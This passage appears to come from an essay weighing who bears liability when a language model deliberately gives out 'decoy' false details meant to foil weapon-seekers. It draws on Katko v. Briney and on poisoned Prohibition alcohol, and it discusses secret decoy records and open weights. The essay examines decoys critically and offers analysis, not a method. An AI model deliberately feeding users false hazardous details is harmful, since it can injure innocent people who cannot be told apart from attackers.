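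The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (Moore, 1971). It reasoned that human life and limb are worth more than property, even when the injured person is a thief, and that an owner may not use a device to do what he would have no right to do in person. It also quoted a legal authority for the point that posting a warning does not create such a right. If the same reasoning applied to decoys, announcing that a model contains them would not by itself excuse an injury.

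The jury instructions that Moore approved make an exception to this rule when the device is used against someone who is committing a violent felony or endangering human life. A person building a weapon to kill people might well fall under the exception, but a teenager experimenting in a garage probably would not, and a researcher with a legitimate question certainly would not. The Brineys' gun would fire on a burglar or anyone else, and a model giving out a decoy often cannot distinguish between users either. The opinion cites earlier cases in which a policeman was killed when he opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop and a boy was killed by a gun attached to the window of a food stand.

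Justice Larson dissented. He thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure anyone, since they claimed they only wanted to frighten intruders. If they had not intended to kill or seriously injure anyone, he would have held them liable only for negligence. His view is more favorable to developers, who presumably want decoys to fail without hurting anyone. But a developer who released a hazardous decoy without expert review could still be negligent.

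Neither opinion settles the law for language models. A decoy is text, and its reader has to choose to act on it, so they bear more responsibility than someone who opens a door. Meyerowitz (2019), in *the Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, considers how the case applies to machines that guard property.

### Who answers for an injury

No court appears to have ruled on an injury from a deliberate decoy. During Prohibition, people disagreed about who was morally responsible for deaths from poisoned industrial alcohol. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League called anyone who drank industrial alcohol "a deliberate suicide". Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, said the government was morally, though not legally, responsible because it kept adding poison when it knew that people would go on drinking the alcohol.

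Wheeler's answer is somewhat persuasive when applied to an adult who defeats a model's safeguards to build a weapon, but not when applied to a neighbour or a doctor. Norris's argument depends on knowledge, and a developer who writes decoys knows more about them than the supermarket knew about its app. The supermarket could say that it never intended the dangerous recipe, whereas the developer chose a specific false detail in the hope that someone would act on it.

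Other people may share the blame, including someone who publishes an altered copy of a model or reposts its answers as reliable. The bootleggers did something similar when they sold poisoned alcohol as safe to drink. Norris still blamed the government, and a developer who can foresee people sharing a model or its answers this way would have a hard time putting all the blame on them.

If a developer keeps its decoys secret, a person injured by following one might have no way to find out what happened. Language models make mistakes anyway, so the developer could let the injury pass as an ordinary error. A confidential record of every decoy, available to accident investigators and poisons specialists, would make that harder and could help with treatment. It would also create another copy of the list for attackers to try to steal.

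A company that runs its own model can withdraw a decoy after the first accident, much as the supermarket restricted its app. Once a model's weights are public, the company can only publish a warning, and a warning specific enough to protect people would also show attackers which detail is false.
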